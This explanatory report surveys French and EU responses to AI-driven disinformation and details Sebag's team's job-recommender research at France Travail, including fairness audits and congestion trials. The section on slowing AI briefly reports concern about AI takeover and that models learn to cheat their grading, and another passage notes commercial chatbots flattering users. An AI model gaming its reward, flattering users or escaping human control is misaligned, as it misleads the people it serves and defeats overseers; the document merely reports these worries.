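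The EU's AI Act adds two labelling duties in Article 50. Providers of generative AI must build in a way to mark its output. Those who use it must disclose deep fakes, as well as AI-written texts that inform the public on matters of public interest. As adopted, the Act applies these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the marking, so some older tools may still produce unmarked content.

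The marking is also fragile. Weil and colleagues explained that a good watermark must resist both removal, which would let AI text pass as human, and copying, which would let someone pass off their own text as a particular model's. Rewriting a text can destroy the mark, and short texts may contain too little of it to detect. The Act requires marking to be reliable and robust, but the group noted that nobody has settled how to measure this. The artificiality score was meant to catch AI content that dishonest users fail to label, so it would have to work in these difficult cases. Neither measure would do much about the open persuasion that Velez and colleagues tested, which takes place in private conversations and does not depend on hiding that an AI is involved.

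### What changed in 2026

By June 2026 the Academy had become more worried. Weil and colleagues called toxic information a structural feature of digital societies and made eleven recommendations. The table lists the six 2024 proposals beside the closest new recommendations.

| December 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatPedia | A platform of teaching resources |
| Statistics on online and offline behaviour | Research on the spread and effects of toxic information, and regular evaluation of the rules |
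| Advisory committee on science in the media | No such committee |
| Observatory of artificial publishing | Built-in pluralism for recommendation algorithms and generative AI |
| Artificiality score | Artificiality score |
| New offence of foreign disinformation | Stronger national defences against foreign interference |

The advisory committee was to follow the model of the British Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with scientific information. Weil and colleagues now reported criticism that many media outlets had cut science journalists after the centre opened, and that industry could supply it with polished arguments faster than public researchers could answer them.

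Several recommendations are new. The group wanted the state to fund fact-checking and Wikipedia as services of general interest, cut off advertising money for disinformation, and make platforms legally responsible for some of their algorithms, as a publisher is for its pages. It also asked for fake accounts to be removed more effectively. It considered existing penalties too weak to deter anyone, and noted that Facebook's share price rose 3.6% after an American regulator fined the company $5 billion in 2019.

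The largest change is the attention to people who believe false information. Tisseron argued that many of them feel despised, so telling them they are wrong only confirms the feeling. He advised first asking about their family and work, and offering help. This takes a lot of time, and nobody the group interviewed claimed to have reached radicalised people or had even tried. The group suggested that chatbots might help because they can seem more patient than a person, but warned that commercial chatbots tend to flatter users and strengthen their existing views.

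Critical thinking remained central in both reports, but Weil and colleagues treated it with more caution. They defined it as judging how much trust a piece of information deserves, because conspiracy theorists also call themselves critical thinkers. They proposed that secondary school pupils use AI to make fake news items and try to convince their classmates, to discover how powerful the tools are. They conceded that a related method, showing people misleading arguments and refuting those arguments in advance, has not proved very effective.

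### Slowing AI or governing information

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, that the world should be able to slow or temporarily suspend the development of the most advanced AI if the risks became too high. The Académie des technologies (2026) responded on 12 June that it wanted society to keep control of how information spreads, and that slowing or stopping AI was not the main issue. It argued that AI had accelerated the damage to public debate but had not caused it, so slower innovation would not fix the underlying problem. The Academy wanted to protect a society's ability to understand the risks of AI and decide about them together, rather than try to remove every risk.

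Some researchers are concerned about a different danger, losing control of AI. Paul Christiano, whose 2017 paper scaled up the approach of Sebag's team, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Forbes Australia* reported the worry that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that models are learning to cheat the grading. Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. On this view, the reason for a slowdown is to give researchers time to find out how to control it.

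The disagreement is about whether humans will keep control of AI. At the end of the Académie des technologies' 2024 report, the working group wrote that its reflections presuppose that they will, one way or another. Christiano and Hinton doubt this, and the Academy's statement of June 2026 contains no argument against them. Its remedies are also slow. Teaching critical thinking from school onwards takes years, so it would help little if Christiano's figure of three years is right.

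The Academy's better argument is that a country has to agree on some facts before it can make any decision, including whether to slow down. That is a reason to repair public debate, but a government could do so while also pursuing a slowdown, so the argument doesn't justify rejecting one.

The statement of 12 June quotes no individual member, so it does not show what Sebag thinks. She did not address the question in her 2024 talk either. Her concern there that people should understand how AI constructs its answers is compatible with both positions. None of these documents contains a statement by her for or against slowing AI.

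## Hiring algorithms and work

Sebag's only known public remark in French about AI and work, in Curien's transcript of the July 2024 talk, is that AI is beginning to regulate human resources. She named no system or employer. No French interview or talk has come to light in which she predicts how many jobs AI will destroy or create. She also co-wrote a French study with Caillou, Kalainathan and colleagues, *Qualité de vie au travail et santé économique des entreprises*, but it is about how the quality of working life affects firms' economic health.

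Her research is much more informative. Since 2018 she and her colleagues have built and tested programs that recommend vacancies to job seekers. Vadore's *Using Data to Improve Job Search* describes the project as a collaboration between LISN, the Paris-Saclay computing laboratory where Sebag works; CREST, an economics centre; and France Travail, the public employment service (called Pôle emploi until 2024). Sebag wrote the papers with Guillaume Bied, Philippe Caillou, Bruno Crépon, Christophe Gaillac and others, so they are not evidence of her personal opinions.

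### How the recommender learns

France Travail's existing tool compares what a job seeker asks for with what a vacancy offers. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a simplified version of it in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*. Occupation and skills each make up about a third of the score, distance a tenth, and the wage less than 7%.

Vadore learns from past hires instead. Its training data, from the former Rhône-Alpes region, include 516,776 vacancies and 75,744 hires. Two neural networks turn the descriptions of a person and a vacancy into lists of numbers, from which the program calculates a score *S* for the pair. For everyone who found work, the program then compares the job they got with other vacancies, and training makes the sum of this quantity as small as possible:

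max(0, *S*(other vacancy) − *S*(actual job) + η)

A comparison adds nothing to the sum if the actual job scores at least η higher than the alternative. The program therefore learns to rank vacancies by how much they resemble successful matches, rather than directly maximising anyone's chance of leaving unemployment.

The two approaches produce very different rankings. On average, Vadore's top recommendation ranked 2,027th by stated wishes, while the top recommendation by stated wishes ranked 4,403rd in Vadore's ranking.

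Bied and colleagues used an economic model to value a vacancy based on *p*, the chance that an application succeeds, and *a*, the chance that the person applies, which indicates how much the job appeals to her. Up to a constant, the value is *p* × (−ln(1 − *a*)). Suppose a woman has a 50% chance of applying for job A and a 2% chance of success if she applies, while for job B the figures are 20% and 6%. She is more likely to end up in job B (1.2% against 1%), but job A has a slightly higher value (0.0139 against 0.0134) because she would gain more from getting it. In practice, people apply for very few recommended jobs, and at such low rates the formula ranks vacancies in almost exactly the same order as the chance of a hire does.

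### Two trials by email

Bied and colleagues ran two randomised trials in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region. They emailed job seekers a link to ten vacancies picked by a randomly assigned algorithm.

The first trial, in March 2022, invited 102,314 people, of whom 18,947 took part. It compared the search-criteria tool, Vadore and three mixtures of the two. The most popular of the five was a mixture that kept the half of the vacancies Vadore rated highest, then ranked those by stated wishes. People clicked on 4.8% of its recommendations, against 4.2% for the search-criteria tool. Only three hires followed, too few to compare the algorithms on hiring.

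The team then added stated wishes and predicted applications to Vadore's inputs. In June 2023 the team invited 150,000 people to a second trial of six algorithms, and 30,973 took part. They applied for jobs from the improved Vadore about twice as often as for jobs from the search-criteria tool, but still for fewer than 1% of the vacancies on their lists. An algorithm trained only to predict applications did about as well.

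The effect on hiring remained unclear. The search-criteria tool led to 0.42 hires per thousand recommendations. One new mixture had roughly three times that rate, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. The study compared five algorithms against this tool, so at least one such result would occur by chance about 40% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

Neither trial included a group that received no recommendations, so they show which lists people responded to, but not whether a list helped anyone find work. Another team tested this in an experiment and, according to DULBEA (2023), an applied economics centre in Brussels, recommendations modestly but significantly raised the chance of finding a job. People did not apply more often, but more of their applications succeeded.

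### Gender gaps

A program that learns from past hires may also learn the inequalities in them, which is a version of Sebag's worry about making existing faults permanent. In *Fairness in job recommendations* (2023), Bied, Gaillac and colleagues audited an earlier recommender from the project, one that France Travail was not using. The program did not receive a job seeker's gender, but it received details that can hint at it, such as number of children, work history and CV text.

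The audit first took the simple difference between the average job recommended to women and to men. It then estimated how much of the difference remained between people with the same stated wishes and qualifications, using the model

*Y* = μ(*Z*) + τ*G* + ε

Here *Y* is a feature of the top recommendation, such as its wage, and *Z* stands for the wishes and qualifications. *G* is 1 for women and 0 for men, μ(*Z*) is the average of *Y* for men with the same *Z*, τ is the remaining gap between women and men, and ε is random variation. Some searches come almost entirely from one sex, which leaves too few people of the other sex to compare, so the team estimated τ only for people whose search details did not make their gender nearly certain.

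| Women's top recommendation compared with men's | All job seekers | Comparable group | Same wishes and qualifications (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | −2.3% | −1.6% | −0.4% |
| Distance from home | −0.47 km | −0.23 km | +0.40 km |
| Permanent contract | −4.0 points | −3.4 points | −1.4 points |
| Weekly hours | −2.9 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Occupation with under 20% women | −41 points | −22 points | −3 points |

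Most of the gaps therefore follow from what people asked for and were qualified to do. The jobs recommended to women were closer to home overall than those recommended to men, but slightly further away than those recommended to men with the same wishes.

Bied and colleagues wrote that wishes and qualifications leave 17% of the wage gap unexplained. They got that figure by dividing the remaining 0.4% gap by the 2.3% gap among all job seekers. Within the comparable group, about a quarter of the gap is unexplained. The share also depends on the statistical method. With a different machine-learning technique, the team found a remaining gap of 1.0%, which would leave more than half of the comparable group's gap unexplained. The gaps have the same direction under all the methods, but their size is less certain than the table suggests.

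An unexplained gap could still come from the labour market rather than the recommender, so the audit compared the recommendations given to people who had found work with the jobs they got. Among those with the same wishes and qualifications, women's actual jobs paid 1.0% less than men's, while their recommended jobs paid 0.5% less. Women were 14 percentage points less likely than men to enter a male-dominated occupation, but only 6 points less likely to have one as their top recommendation. On these measures, the recommender did not widen existing gaps, and it narrowed some of them.

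The paper's discussion omits an exception, distance. Women took jobs 1.7 km closer to home than comparable men and applied for jobs 4.3 km closer, yet the jobs recommended to them were half a kilometre further away. The program seems to have missed the preference for nearby jobs that women's behaviour clearly shows. Such a mismatch comes from the system itself, not from people's stated wishes.

Stated wishes are also an imperfect standard of fairness. A woman may ask for shorter hours because nobody else can look after her children, or avoid well-paid jobs because she underestimates her chances. But *Fairness* (2025), a TAU internship proposal that Sebag co-supervised, raises the possibility that she willingly accepts a lower wage in exchange for some other advantage. The proposal also notes that the EU's AI Act treats algorithms for human resources as high-risk.

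To reduce the gaps, Bied and colleagues trained a second program to predict a person's gender from the recommender's internal numbers, and penalised the recommender when the predictions were accurate. The original recommender ranked the job a person eventually got in its top 20 in 35.1% of cases. This fell to 33.5% with the strongest penalty. Women lost slightly more accuracy than men, 1.8 points against 1.3.

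In return, the simple wage gap among people who had found work shrank from 1.2% to 0.1%, and the gap in permanent contracts from 5.1 points to 1.1. The weakest penalty narrowed both gaps just as much and reduced accuracy by only half a point, so there was little reason to use a stronger one.

Accuracy here means agreement with past hires, which may reflect recruiters' prejudices, so some of the lost accuracy may not harm job seekers. But if people ignore the adjusted recommendations because they find them irrelevant, the adjustment will not reduce inequality. According to Vadore, the team plans randomised trials to test this.

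### Congestion

Even a fair and accurate job recommender can fail if it sends too many people to the same vacancies. Suppose it sends 100 people to the same 10 vacancies, each with one post, and predicts that each person has a 30% chance of getting a job. The predictions add up to 30 hires, but there are only 10 posts, so at least 90 people won't get one. If it sent them to 100 different vacancies where each had only a 20% chance, about 20 would find work, twice as many, even though each recommendation would look worse.

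The two email trials did not account for this problem because their algorithms ranked vacancies for each person separately. In *Designing labor market recommender systems*, Alfonso Naya, Bied and colleagues found that the algorithm trained on hires increased congestion, which greatly reduced its performance.

The team's first remedy was optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about moving things from many origins to many destinations at the lowest total cost. *Congestion-Avoiding Job Recommendation with Optimal Transport* (Bied, Perennes and colleagues, 2021) started from each person's predicted chances and used the technique to spread recommendations over more vacancies. *RECTO* (Bied, Perennes and colleagues, 2023), a French-language paper that Sebag co-wrote, tested the approach on dating and labour-market data and found a trade-off between precision and congestion.

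Spreading recommendations also helps "orphan" vacancies, which attract few or no applicants. Nathan, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *JoLA*, measured the trade-off on data from the American site CareerBuilder, with 3,876 job seekers and 4,337 vacancies. Each person received ten recommendations, enough for every vacancy to reach eight people. Only 35% of vacancies reached that many under ordinary training, compared with 64% when the team penalised the program for leaving vacancies below eight. However, the share of people whose ten recommendations included a vacancy they had actually applied for fell from 55% to 49%. The test used records of past applications, so it cannot show whether the wider spread would lead to more hires.

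*Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026) cites a large-scale experiment in which Altmann and colleagues gave online job-search advice to real job seekers. According to the paper, the gains in employment and earnings shrank as more people received the advice.

The Vadore team designed a much larger trial to measure this effect in France. Nathan (2025), in *Testing Recommender System with jobseekers in France*, registered a plan to send weekly emails with ten vacancies from February to December 2025. The team divided Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes into 3,060 small labour markets, defined by occupation and area, and assigned a quarter of them at random to each of four conditions:

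- Nobody receives recommendations.
- 25% of job seekers receive recommendations from Vadore.
- 90% of job seekers receive recommendations from Vadore.
- 25% of job seekers receive recommendations from France Travail's existing tool.

The design also depends on people who receive no emails. If they find fewer jobs in a market where 90% of their competitors receive recommendations than in one where nobody does, the emails have partly moved jobs from one person to another. The team expected about 500,000 participants. The registered end date is 31 December 2026, and the team does not appear to have published results yet.

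### Recruitment and the number of jobs

France Travail already uses several AI tools. One of them, Match FT, identifies suitable candidates, according to franceinfo's *France Travail utilise l'intelligence artificielle pour faciliter le retour à l'emploi* (2026). Management says the tools let staff concentrate on personal contact, as Boursorama's *Chez France Travail, l'IA s'installe, pour les agents et les demandeurs d'emploi* (2026) reports. But a written question at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, cited graduates with five years of higher education who had received suggestions for unrelated seasonal work. These are individual complaints and don't show how often this happens.

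Whether such systems "regulate" human resources, as Sebag put it, depends on who can ignore them. Job seekers ignored nearly all of Vadore's suggestions, and the emails in the large trial said the recommendations did not affect their duty to look for work. A program that helps choose candidates has more power, because a person left off the shortlist may never know. J-PAL's *Recommender System in the Labor-Market* describes a planned trial of such a program, and Sebag is one of the researchers. France Travail's advisers will use AI suggestions when drawing up shortlists for employers, and the team will check whether the program ranks women or people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods too low.

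None of these studies can settle how many jobs AI will remove or create. A recommender mostly affects who fills a vacancy and how quickly. It might add some employment by filling posts that would have stayed empty, which the large trial may detect, or by encouraging firms to advertise jobs for which they had expected no applicants. But total employment also depends on how many tasks firms hand over to AI, whether lower costs bring them more customers, and what new occupations appear. Researchers would have to track employment in firms and occupations that adopt AI and compare it with employment in those that don't. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires sociales* records a separate round table on that question, at which the deputies heard two economists and a forecaster from Unédic, the body that runs French unemployment insurance.
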